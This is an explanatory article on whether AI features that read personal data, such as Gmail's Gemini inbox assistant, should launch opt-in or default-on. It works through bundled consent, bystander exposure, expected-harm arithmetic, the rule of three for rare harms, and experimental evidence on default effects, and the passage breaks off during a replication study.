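# Opt-in and default-on release of AI features that use sensitive personal data

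## What a default decides when an AI feature uses personal data

When a company adds an AI feature to an email service, a phone or a health app, it has to decide whether the feature starts using people's messages, photos or records straight away or waits until each person asks for it. This decision sets the default, which is the setting a user ends up with by doing nothing. Designers and regulators argued about defaults for newsletters and cookies long before language models existed. The question is harder for AI features because an assistant often becomes more useful the more personal data it can read.

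Email shows the problem well. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes an inbox assistant built on Gemini, the company's family of AI models. The assistant condenses long threads into a few key points and answers questions such as which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year. It also identifies who matters to the user, partly by inferring relationships from the text of messages. Google says Gmail has 3 billion users, so a decision about one default setting can affect a lot of people.

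### Four starting positions

Picture a user who opens the inbox to find a dentist's appointment and has no interest in settings that day.

With a *default-on* (or opt-out) release, the feature is active until the user switches it off. The dentist's thread opens with a summary at the top because the model has already processed the mail. A user who does nothing is treated as having agreed. Google released summaries and drafting to business customers this way in November 2026, according to *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026).

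An *opt-in* feature is inactive until the user switches it on. Until then, our user sees the ordinary inbox, perhaps with an invitation to try the feature, and the assistant reads nothing. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* uses the term for a different feature, which lets the conversational version of Google Search draw on a subscriber's Gmail and photos.

An *active choice* requires the user to answer yes or no before continuing, with neither answer preselected. Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, a help page for administrators, describes a similar approach. If the administrator sets no value, a pop-up window in Gmail asks each user to choose. The company still has to decide what happens when someone closes the app without answering, so an active choice usually has an ordinary default too.

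A *preselected toggle* is a consent screen on which the "yes" switch is already set, so anyone who presses "accept" agrees to the feature. Our user wants the dentist's email, presses the button and now has the assistant. The result is much the same as with default-on, except that the company can cite the click as consent.

In a workplace, the user may not choose the setting. Alamo wrote for business owners who would rather choose once for the whole staff, in which case an employee's "default" is whatever the owner picked.

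### One switch, several decisions

A company that runs an AI feature on personal data has to decide where to process the data, how long to keep them, whether its staff may read them, whether to train future models on them, and who else may see or use them. The switch that turns the feature on often covers all of these decisions as well.

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, separated these decisions. They split the first one in two, since a person may want an assistant available but not want it working in the background. To test whether separate controls were feasible, they built eight small demonstration systems. In one, a patient asks an assistant what a blood pressure reading means. Unless the patient states a preference, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training dataset and an outside pharmaceutical advertising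 platform. The patient can block each of those separately and still get the same answer, so answering the question doesn't depend on the advertising. The demonstration doesn't show how much of a burden separate controls would be for a commercial product.

The connection between Gmail and Google Search is a good real example because its main switch is opt-in. The table shows what else comes with it, based on a Google help page and, for advertising, *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), a check of Google's terms by the online community anoni.net.

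| Decision | What happens once a user connects Gmail |
|---|---|
| Does the feature run? | Yes, and all Search services get access, including Maps, Shopping and Translate |
| Do data leave the device? | The mail already sits on Google's servers, so the user has no separate choice here |
| How long does the company keep them? | Disconnecting Gmail does not clear the Search history, which the user has to delete separately |
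| May staff read them? | Reviewers, including outside contractors, see a subset of the data |
| Do they train models? | Google does not train directly on the inbox, but it does train on summaries, excerpts and inferences; for a short email the "summary" may be the whole email |
| Who else can use them? | Advertisers get no access to the inbox, but since October 2026 Google may use the same summaries and inferences to choose ads |

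Someone who connects Gmail to get restaurant tips has therefore opted in to one thing and been given several others by default. Each decision has its own default, and the company asks the user to opt in to only one.

A feature can also be on for everyone while a use of data is off. People easily confuse "software processes my email" with "my email trains the model", and even a security firm has done so. In November 2025, Malwarebytes told Gmail users how to switch off "smart features" after reports that Google had enrolled them in AI training. According to BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*, Google replied that the features were years old and that it did not train Gemini on Gmail content, and Malwarebytes corrected its post. (The Search connection, with its training on summaries, came later.)

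Bundles also span products and grow over time. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, complained that anyone who wants Gemini in Google's documents and spreadsheets has to take it in Gmail as well. In another demonstration by Kochar and colleagues, a user lets a productivity assistant open files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks behaviour. Unless the system checks for new kinds of tool, both can run under the original consent as soon as the update ships, even though that consent didn't mention them.

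A phone can run a small model locally and send nothing to the company, which is rarely an option for web mail. The data then can't leak from the company's servers, and the company can't have staff review the data or use them for training unless the phone uploads something later. Running the model locally does little to protect the data from someone who picks up the unlocked phone.

### Sensitive data, stated and inferred

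Sensitive personal data are data whose exposure can do serious harm, such as data about health, sexuality, biometrics, finances or location, and private messages. Legal definitions are narrower and vary by country. People give a good deal of this data directly to AI systems. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had a language model grade 179,057 conversations, and about 21% contained personal health information. Most of that was mild, such as an age next to a question about exercise. But 3.6% of all conversations carried a high risk, typically because they included a stigmatised condition, a named clinic or a patient number. The two researchers checked 200 cases by hand and agreed with the model's grades in 188.

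The researchers also looked at ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from one conversation for use in later ones. Of 7,051 saved entries, fewer than 5% followed an explicit request to remember something. The test searched for phrases like "remember this", so it will have missed some requests worded differently, but hardly enough to account for the remaining entries. The entries tended to record passing questions as lasting traits. One entry, which the researchers altered to hide the person's identity, recorded outpatient treatment for opioid addiction.

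An AI system can also infer sensitive facts that nobody typed. MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026) summarises two studies on this. In 2013 researchers at Cambridge used only the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers to distinguish gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. In 2024 a team at ETH Zurich had language models infer attributes such as location, income and sex from ordinary Reddit posts. The models were up to 85% accurate on the first try, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of having people do it. Neither study used email, but an inbox would presumably reveal more because it contains things like pharmacy receipts and appointment reminders.

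Kochar and colleagues show that a few everyday actions can give an AI feature sensitive personal data. In one demonstration, a classifier uses eight web searches to build a profile of a person's health, money, housing, mental health and employment. The searches include the side effects of metformin (a diabetes drug), food benefits and signs of anxiety. They did not measure how often such profiles are right, and a wrong profile can also harm the person. In another demonstration, a user drafts an email to a manager about a raise and deletes a sentence about treatment costs before sending it, but the writing assistant keeps a record of the edits.

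This makes a promise to leave out sensitive data hard to keep. A company can exclude messages from hospitals and still infer a diagnosis from other data. Google bars advertisers from targeting people by health or sexual orientation. MindLounge correctly notes that this rule restricts what the company does with an inference but doesn't stop the model from making it.

### People who never saw the switch

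A *bystander* is someone whose data a feature processes because somebody else uses the feature, such as a person who emails a user. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), a commentary on a draft EU law, describes a case in which Alice and Bob both agree to let their email provider analyse their messages. Alice then writes to Bob in detail about Carol. The provider learns a lot about Carol, who did not agree to this and may not even use the service.

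*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that end up involving people other than their user. These bystanders are mainly drawn in through the user's mail, calendar and documents, or through a microphone or camera that picks up whoever is nearby, and they have no settings page of their own. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) found that makers of smart-home devices tend to handle this with disclaimers and leave the device's owner responsible for guests.

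Switching the feature off in one's own account gives limited protection, because recipients' assistants can still process one's messages. Suppose a person writes to 50 people about a divorce, and each recipient has an independent 5% chance of having turned on an inbox assistant. The chance that at least one assistant processes the news is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An opt-in default with low uptake greatly reduces the number of assistants that process the message, but the chance that at least one does can remain high.

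### How the harm happens

The most straightforward harm is theft of a stored archive. Someone who breaks into an account or a company's servers can take years of material at once. An AI feature can make the stolen material more valuable because it has already sorted the material into summaries and memory entries.

Personal data can be exposed by accident as well as by theft, such as when a user misreads a "share" button or an engineer's mistake shows one customer's data to another. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which two people ran the same application in separate sessions, but the application's shared temporary storage did not distinguish between them.

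Exposure to a partner, a relative or an employer is probably the most common of these harms, and the company is unlikely to hear about it. Households share tablets and subscriptions, and the review includes a shared voice assistant that could reveal to one person what another had told it in confidence. For somebody planning to leave a violent partner, or hiding an illness from a boss, this can be the worst kind of leak.

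The least familiar risk is that a model will reproduce its training data. Language models can memorise passages of text, so one trained on private messages may later output part of them to a stranger.

On any given day, these harms affect almost no one. A break-in needs an attacker and a weakness, and a leak from a model needs unusual text and the right prompt. But the damage can include a lost job, blackmail or violence, and it is often irreversible. A person can't change a diagnosis the way they can change a stolen password. Nobody can recall copies from strangers, and a company that has trained a model on a message can't simply delete the message from the model. Because nearly everyone who uses the feature has a good experience, satisfaction scores are a poor measure of the danger.

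### The case for default-on

Many people who would benefit from an inbox assistant will never find the setting that turns it on. They include some who would benefit most, such as people who struggle to read long messages or receive more than they can handle. Not turning it on isn't evidence that they object to it. Spam filters already read everything email users receive, and making them opt-in would leave the least technical users with the most fraud. If a feature is safe and useful, people who don't look for the setting miss its benefits for as long as it is off by default.

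The other half of the argument is that developers learn more from default-on release. People who volunteer for new features are likely to be more enthusiastic and technical than other users, so a developer who hears only from them may miss faults that affect everyone else. Broad use brings in other languages, older phones and more unusual inboxes. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants people to be able to refuse, acknowledges in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that language-model tools tend to get more accurate and useful as they train on more information.

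### The case for opt-in

Leaving a default-on feature running isn't evidence of agreement, because people can't refuse something they haven't noticed. Companies don't make these features easy to notice. Kochar and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 30 AI products in October 2026 and found a stated default for only 40% of the privacy controls and related settings. With opt-in, the company has to explain the feature well enough for someone to want it, which is a good requirement for a product that reads people's mail.

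The stronger argument for making a new feature opt-in is that nobody yet knows how often it goes wrong, but the company can limit how many people's data it processes while the risks are uncertain. If the feature turns out to be safe, the company can switch it on for everyone later, and users will have gone some months without summaries. If it turns out to leak data, changing the setting later won't bring the data back. Kochar and colleagues would go further and make minimal use of data the legally enforceable baseline, with exceptions only for people who demonstrably understood what they were agreeing to. EFF demands only that people always be able to opt out of training.

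Much of the disagreement shrinks if companies decide separately whether to run a feature and whether to collect, review or keep the data. People who never open settings benefit from the feature running, but that doesn't justify letting contractors read their mail or keeping their history after they leave. Developers benefit from collecting data, and much of that benefit goes to future users, while the people whose data is collected bear the risk now. A company could switch summaries on for everybody and still ask before doing anything else with the text. That would not resolve the problem for bystanders or for anyone whose summaries appear on a shared screen. It also wouldn't work for a feature like memory, whose purpose is to keep data.

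## How to calculate exposure and the chance of finding a rare harm

How many people a default endangers depends on how many have the feature, how many of them end up with it switched on, and how often it seriously harms someone. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of victims in a year:

expected victims = N × a × p

N is the number of users, a is the share of them with the feature active under the chosen default, and p is the chance that an active user suffers serious harm within a year. The exposure is N × a, leaving bystanders aside for now.

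Suppose an inbox assistant has 100 million users and p is 1 in 100,000. These numbers and the active shares below are invented for illustration; a later section gives measured shares. If the feature is opt-in and 20% of users switch it on, 20 million people are exposed and about 200 are harmed each year. If it is default-on and 5% switch it off, 95 million are exposed and about 950 are harmed. Opt-in leads to less harm here only because fewer people use the assistant, and the risk to each person who uses it is the same.

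### The people whom the default moves

In the example, 75 million people keep whatever setting the company picked, and they account for all of the 750 extra victims. The default makes little difference to the other 25 million beyond a few clicks, because 20 million want the assistant enough to switch it on themselves and 5 million dislike it enough to switch it off.

Default-on makes those 75 million people better off on average only if

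b > p × H

where b is the yearly benefit to each of them and H is the size of the harm, both in money. Suppose b is $5 and H is $100,000. The expected harm is $1 per person, so default-on leaves them $4 ahead on average, or $300 million a year in total. If H is $1 million, the expected harm is $10 and they lose $5 each, or $375 million in total. The software is identical in both cases. The answer changes because of a judgement about how bad it is when, say, an employer learns of an illness.

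Putting a price on that is awkward, but the company can instead calculate the value of H at which the two sides balance. If b is $5 and p is 1 in 100,000, that value is $500,000. The company then only has to decide whether the harm is worse than losing $500,000. It probably isn't if a relative sees an embarrassing email, but it probably is if a violent partner finds out about a planned move.

The value of b should be the average benefit to the people default-on would add, who may value the feature far less than people who went looking for the setting. If those who sought it out get $40 a year from it and the other 75 million get $5, the average active user gets about $12. That is more than an expected harm of $10, so default-on looks like a good idea, even though it makes the 75 million people it adds worse off. Using the average for all active users can also understate b, since people who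 struggle with long messages might gain the most and never open the settings.

Multiplying an average risk by an average harm can also understate the expected loss, because the people most likely to be harmed often have the most to lose. In the earlier case where H is $100,000, suppose that 1% of the moved users face ten times the usual risk and would suffer ten times the usual damage. Their expected loss is $100 each, against $1 for everyone else, which raises the average across all moved users from $1 to $1.99.

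### What the economics of defaults adds

Economists developed the theory of optimal defaults mainly for American workplace pensions, where an employer has to set a savings rate for staff who don't choose one. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models an employee who loses a little in each period when the default differs from the rate that suits them. Changing the rate takes effort that varies from day to day, so it can make sense to wait for a convenient moment. Employees in the model also procrastinate, because they give too much weight to immediate effort compared with later gains.

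The best policy depends on how much people's needs differ and how badly they procrastinate. If procrastination is mild, the default should be in the middle of what people want when their needs are similar, but a default at one end can do better when needs vary widely, because the people it suits least will quickly switch to another option. If people procrastinate badly, the employer should make everyone choose.

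An AI feature that reads private mail seems like a good candidate for active choice, because people put off opening settings pages and their needs differ greatly between, say, someone with nothing to hide and someone concealing a pregnancy from their family. But Carroll and colleagues assume that employees know better than their employer what suits them. They warn that their results may not apply to investment choices, where many employees are poorly informed and a well-chosen default is probably better than a forced choice.

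The inbox assistant is a mixture of the two. Users know how much damage a leak would do in their own lives, which the company can't know. The company is better placed to estimate p, though at launch it doesn't know p either. If it makes users answer yes or no without telling them anything about the risk, neither side has the information it needs to make a good decision. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) builds a theory of default rules around such information costs and lists data privacy among the fields in which policymakers have rushed to set "sticky" defaults.

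A simpler rule of thumb is to choose the default that the fewest people opt out of. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) shows that some version of this rule is approximately right in a wide range of cases, provided that opting out takes little effort. For a yes-or-no setting, the rule means picking the option that most people want, while giving more weight to people who find opting out harder. When opting out is easy, nearly everyone who minds the default changes it, so the main thing left to minimise is the effort of opting out. The weighting matters for AI features because the least technical users have the most trouble with settings.

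In the example, 5% of users turn the assistant off when it starts on, 20% turn it on when it starts off, and the other 75% keep either setting. A company could use the unweighted rule to defend default-on because fewer users leave that setting, but the 75% who stay with either one are hardly evidence of what users want. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's main simulations cover opt-out rates from 95% down to 40%, far above the rates in the example. They also note that their results don't apply to people who never opt out. If the population consists of people who always opt out and people who never do, they write, the designer's problem is to find the best default for the second group. For an AI feature, that means comparing b with p × H for the people who keep whichever setting they are given. To learn what those people would want, the company could make a trial group choose, a method Bernheim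 and Mueller Gastell also suggest.

### Waiting while the risk is unknown

The break-even condition needs a value for p, which the company doesn't have at launch. It may believe that the feature is probably fine but has some chance of being badly flawed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about such risks over time, optimal adoption is gradual and typically speeds up later.

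Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that this depends on how the learning happens. If a harm only shows up in real use, waiting does not reveal it. In his two-period model, a planner decides what share of people get the technology in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share, so only a release to everyone is certain to show whether it is harmful.

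Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, and next period's results count at 90% of their value. The expected damage is 1.2, which exceeds the benefit, so a planner who could never learn whether the technology is harmful would not release it. If the planner can withdraw it after the first period, releasing it to everyone is the better choice. Full release loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but there is a 70% chance of discovering that the technology is safe and keeping it, which is worth 0.63.

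If the planner can't withdraw it, the people who got a harmful technology in the first period go on suffering in the second. With the same 30% chance of harm, the best choice is to release to nobody. If the chance is 20%, the best choice is to start with about 69% of people, whereas a planner who could withdraw it would start with everyone. (These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's model. The thresholds printed in the January 2024 draft contain algebra slips, though his general conclusion holds.)

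A company can quickly switch off a feature that uses personal data, but that may not end the risk. If the assistant summarised each email and then discarded the text, switching it off does end the risk, and Gans's case for wide early release has some merit. But people stay exposed if the company kept the history or trained a model on it. A company that wants to learn from a wide release therefore has a good reason to keep as little data as possible during it.

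A developer can also run a beta test, which releases a feature to a limited group of users before the general release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The chance that n testers produce useful information is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that guarantees it and α is below 1. If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, then 10,000 testers give a 10% chance and 250,000 give a 50% chance. As α gets close to zero, a handful of testers is enough. If κ is the whole population, only a full release is certain to produce useful information.

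Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society. They recommend that a regulator decide whether a product needs a limited test and use the results to allow or refuse the wider release. For a privacy risk, the usefulness of this approach depends heavily on how many users it takes to find the harm.

### What a trial without incidents can rule out

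Suppose n people use the feature for a year and none of them comes to harm. If each faces the same independent risk p, the chance of such a quiet year is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a quiet year would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a given complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the formula only when n is above 30.

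If a company observes no harm among 300,000 users, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 100,000. It also needs about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of missing such a harm.

The bound is pessimistic, and the true risk is probably lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which comes to 1 in 750,000 after 300,000 users with no observed harm. They find this estimate more useful than the bound for comparing two procedures. The bound seems safer for deciding whether to expose another 75 million people to the risk of a severe harm.

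For people who use the feature only because it is on by default, default-on release is worthwhile only if p is below b/H. By the rule of three, a trial that finds no cases of harm must include at least 3H/b users to show that p is this low. With a benefit of $5, that is 60,000 users for a harm of $100,000 and 600,000 for a harm of $1 million.

These figures are all user-years, because p is a yearly risk. A company can test faster by using 3.6 million people for a month instead of 300,000 for a year, but this works only for harms that show up within the month. An employer who sees a health summary in March, for example, might not act on it until the autumn. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the company changes the model in a way that could affect the risk.

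### Better detection can replace exposure

The calculation so far assumes that the company hears about every incident. If people notice and report only a share r of incidents, the number of users needed rises to 3/(p × r). When p is 1 in 100,000 and r is 1%, that is 30 million users instead of 300,000. The table shows the chance that the company learns of at least one incident for the same p.

| Users for one year | Expected victims | Chance of hearing of one, if people report every incident | Chance of hearing of one, if people report 1% |
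|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 3% |
| 3 million | 30 | Over 99.9% | 26% |
| 30 million | 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A reporting rate of 1% is realistic. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), given to the US Senate by a former leader of Facebook's user safety work who later consulted for Instagram, describes surveys in which 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those people reported the content. Reporting is somewhat more common in medicine, which has trained staff and official reporting systems. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. At a reporting rate of 6%, the company would need 5 million users.

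The reporting rate for privacy harms may well be low, because the people harmed may not suspect the cause. A patient who gets a rash after taking a new drug can at least suspect the drug, but a job applicant who gets no reply has no reason to suspect an AI email summary on someone else's screen.

The number of victims before discovery also depends on the reporting rate, r. By the time a company has a 95% chance of having received at least one report, the expected number of victims is 3/r, whatever p is. This is 3 people if users report everything and 300 if they report 1%. At 1% reporting, the company needs 30 million user-years to reach that point. Default-on release, with 95 million users, gets there in just under four months, while opt-in release, with 20 million, takes a year and a half, but the expected number of victims is 300 in both cases.

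This weakens the argument that wide release protects people by revealing problems quickly. Default-on release does let the company find out sooner, and if the feature is safe, more people benefit from it in the meantime. But when a harm affects users independently of one another, no fewer people are harmed before the company finds out. After that, each month spent on a fix adds about 79 victims under default-on release, compared with 17 under opt-in.

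Better detection reduces both the exposure needed and the number of victims. Raising the reporting rate from 1% to 10% cuts the number of users needed from 30 million to 3 million, and the expected victims from 300 to 30. Ordinary design work can provide some of this improvement. Bejar describes a Facebook reporting tool for bullying and harassment that only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed at first. After his team reworked it with help from teenagers, 82% completed it, even though it had more steps and covered more problems. These percentages exclude teenagers who never opened the tool, so they don't measure the share of all incidents reported to Facebook. But the increase suggests that low reporting is partly a result of the company's own design.

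A company can also survey its users. Instagram has a survey that asks a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience, according to an internal document in a Molly Rose Foundation appendix published by the British regulator Ofcom. Surveys work well for common problems, but if a harm affects 1 in 100,000 people, a survey of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a victim, who would also have to know what had happened.

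For rare leaks, it makes more sense to check the system directly than to rely on a victim noticing. Engineers can plant invented secrets in test accounts and check whether they appear in anyone else's results. They can also scan logs for one customer's text in another customer's session, but this adds a privacy risk because it means more processing of the same messages. Planted secrets avoid that problem and seem the better place to start.

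### Three kinds of harm

The rule of three only works for some harms. Adding users is a poor way to find a design flaw, meaning a fault that appears every time someone does a particular thing. For example, the review by Chen and colleagues describes an application whose shared storage failed to tell two people's sessions apart. One tester with two accounts could have found this flaw in an afternoon, but a million ordinary users might never notice it, or might notice only after one of them had read a stranger's data. Finding such flaws depends on the tester's skill and imagination. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming, in which a developer hires experts to look for weaknesses, but leave it out of their model for simplicity.

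Other harms affect users more or less independently, such as when someone leaves a tablet on the kitchen table with a summary showing, or presses "share" by mistake. No single tester can estimate how often this happens across millions of households, so the company needs to test with many users and can use the rule of three to calculate how many.

Some harms appear only at scale. Criminals who have little reason to study an assistant with 300,000 users have plenty of reason to study one with access to 95 million inboxes. If the risk to each user grows in proportion to the number of active users and reaches 1 in 100,000 at 20 million, opt-in still produces 200 victims a year. Default-on produces about 4,500, rather than the 950 it would produce if the risk stayed constant, because it has 4.75 times as many users and each faces 4.75 times the risk.

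A small trial would give almost no warning of this. With 300,000 users, the risk to each would be so low that the company would have less than a 5% chance of seeing a single case, even with perfect detection. A trial with no cases would correctly reflect the low risk at that size, but not the risk at the larger size the company intends to reach. Attackers' interest probably doesn't grow this smoothly with the number of users, and they may ignore a product completely until it is worth attacking. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues includes a similar effect, in which the outside harm to each household, including those that don't use the product, grows with the number of users.

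For this kind of harm, the company has to anticipate the attack. It can pay people to attack the system as if it were already popular, and limit what a successful attacker could take. It can also add users in stages and watch whether the risk per user rises, as a later section discusses.

### When the wrong people volunteer

The rule of three assumes that the people in the trial resemble those who will get the feature later, but volunteers often don't. For example, people who are hiding something from a partner or an employer have good reason to avoid a new tool that reads their messages.

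Suppose that 5% of users are vulnerable in this way and that the harm falls only on them. An overall risk of 1 in 100,000 then means a risk of 1 in 5,000 for each vulnerable person. A random sample of 300,000 users would include about 15,000 vulnerable people and have a 95% chance of including at least one victim. But if only 0.5% of volunteers are vulnerable, a trial with 300,000 volunteers would include about 1,500 vulnerable people, and the chance of including at least one victim would fall to 26%.

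The bound weakens by the same factor by which vulnerable people are under-represented. If the trial finds no harm, the company can say only that the risk to vulnerable people is below 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. Across all users, that is 1 in 10,000, ten times weaker than the 1 in 100,000 that the rule of three seems to give. To reach 1 in 100,000, the company would need 3 million volunteers with the same mix of people, and no number would be enough if none of them were vulnerable.

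This supports one argument for default-on release, that developers learn too little from enthusiasts. But it justifies a representative sample rather than default-on release, and 300,000 randomly chosen users are as representative as 95 million. The company could also recruit vulnerable people, since 15,000 of them provide as much information about this harm as 300,000 users in general, but the people with the most to lose would then be the first exposed. Staff could instead act out the situations with invented data, which is slower and less realistic but harms nobody.

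### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formulas assume that each user's risk is independent of everyone else's, but one break-in at the company's servers can harm many users at once. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a theft that harms 950,000 people also averages 950 victims a year, even though almost every year has none. The average understates the harm of such a theft, because courts, banks and support services couldn't cope with nearly a million victims in the same week.

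For a theft like this, a year without a break-in counts as one observation, even with 95 million users. The upper bound on the yearly chance of a break-in is 95% after one such year and still 26% after ten. Neither opt-in nor default-on release can produce enough experience to rule out such a disaster, so the evidence has to come from security engineering and from what has happened at other companies.

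N × a also leaves out bystanders. If each active user's mail involves 50 other people, and each of them faces a fiftieth of the user's risk, the expected number of victims doubles. Bystanders get none of the benefit b, and they have no "report a problem" button, so the company is least likely to hear about harm to them. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that when people choose from a sliding scale, such as a savings rate, effects on outsiders generally move the best default away from the most popular choice, in the direction that helps the outsiders. They don't work out the same result for a yes-or-no switch, but harm to bystanders clearly belongs on the side of p × H.

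H, the dollar value assigned to the harm, is the weakest part of the calculation. One way to estimate it is to ask how much people would want to be paid to accept a small risk. If they would want $10 to accept a 1-in-100,000 chance of the harm, the implied H is $1 million. That doesn't mean anyone would agree to suffer the harm for $1 million, and under default-on release nobody has asked them about even the small risk. Adding up gains and losses also lets small conveniences for 75 million people outweigh ruin for 750 others, who receive no compensation from the people who gained.

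For the worst harms, a company can set the highest risk it is willing to impose instead of putting a price on the harm. If it set a limit of 1 in 10 million per user-year for violence that follows a leak, by the rule of three it would need 30 million user-years without a case to show that the risk was below the limit, assuming it heard about every case. If only 1% of cases were reported, it would need 3 billion user-years without a report.

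## Experiments on how defaults change what people choose

In the worked example, 20% of users had the inbox assistant running under opt-in and 95% did under default-on. This gap of 75 percentage points is the default effect. Researchers measure default effects by randomly assigning people to one default or the other. They usually find effects well below 75 points, but disagree about how far below.

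### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) sorts explanations for the effect of defaults under three labels. *Ease* means that keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it takes a click, a search through menus or some thought. *Endorsement* means that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. *Endowment* means that people treat the default as something they already have, so a change looks like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

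These explanations have different implications for an AI feature. If people keep the default to avoid effort, a company can weaken the effect by putting a clear switch on the first screen. If they take the default as advice, a prominent switch won't help much, but learning that the company profits from the data might. If endowment is at work, the starting point changes what people want, so they will be reluctant to give up either the privacy their mail has always had or the summaries they have had for a month.

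Experimenters test whether effort explains a default's effect by putting both answers on one screen, a single click apart, and measuring how much of the effect remains. They test whether people treat the default as an endorsement by varying the relationship between the person who sets it and the person who faces it. *Defaults and effortful tasks* (Behlen, Himmler and Jäckle, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which Altmann and colleagues varied this relationship and found that defaults work better when the two people's interests align.

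Experimenters test for the endowment effect by changing what people believe they start with. Willis (2014), in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, cites an experiment in which people were five times more likely to reject cash for their data if they believed the data were private by default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a gift-card experiment to explain why people who say they value privacy give it up for small rewards. Few people buy privacy when tracking is the default.

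Jachimowicz and colleagues also compared published studies and found that defaults had larger effects where they seemed to work through endorsement or endowment. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the studies also differed in other ways.

### Asking people whether to contact them again

The classic experiments on privacy defaults used a fairly harmless request. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. One group saw an empty box beside "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2% agreed by ticking it. For another group, the empty box was beside "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys". Only 3.7% ticked it, so 96.3% agreed by leaving it empty.

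The two groups also read different sentences, so the default may not explain the whole difference. Johnson and colleagues therefore showed two more groups the same sentences with the box already ticked. Agreement was 73.8% for "Notify me" and 69.2% for "Do NOT notify me". With the wording held constant, the default moved agreement by 26 or 27 points, and the wording accounted for the remaining 22 points or so.

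The ticked boxes also show that inattention can't explain the whole effect. If people had skipped the question, ticking the boxes in advance would have reversed the original results. Instead, both groups ended up near 70%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that a visible tick alerts some people that they have a decision to make. If so, people are probably less likely to keep a preselected toggle on a consent screen than a default setting they never see.

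In a second experiment, 235 panel members chose between "yes" and "no" buttons. Some saw one answer preselected. Others saw neither preselected, and the survey reminded them if they tried to skip the question, which makes this an active choice.

| Wording | Refusal preselected | Nothing preselected | Agreement preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 59.9% agreed | 88.5% agreed | 89.2% agreed |
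| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 44.2% agreed | 70.8% agreed | 76.9% agreed |

The default changed agreement by 29 to 33 points, even though switching it took only one click. So small an effort can hardly explain the difference, but the effort of thinking about the choice might.

People who had to choose agreed almost as often as people who found agreement preselected. Johnson and colleagues caution that their participants were mostly well disposed to further surveys, having already volunteered for one. If people disliked the offer, requiring them to choose might produce an agreement rate much closer to the rate when refusal is preselected. The result therefore doesn't prove that opt-in hides what users really want, as a supporter of default-on release might argue. The researchers suggest that websites preselect nothing if they want to separate interested users from uninterested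 ones.

The experiments were small. The second had about 39 people in each group, so any one percentage could easily be off by 10 points. The wording "Do NOT notify me" also raised agreement in the first experiment but lowered it in the second. Education and experience online made no detectable difference to the effect of the default or the wording, but samples this small would reveal only large differences.

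### A larger replication

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan before collecting data. They also repeated Johnson and Goldstein's well-known 2003 experiment, in which people imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor.

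A replication of the 2003 organ-donation study also found that defaults changed people's choices, but the effect was smaller. In the 2003 study, 42% agreed to donate when the default was not to donate, and 82% when the default was to donate, a difference of 40 points. In the replication, the figures were 62.5% and 73.5%, a difference of 11 points. When the replication preselected neither option, 69.7% agreed.

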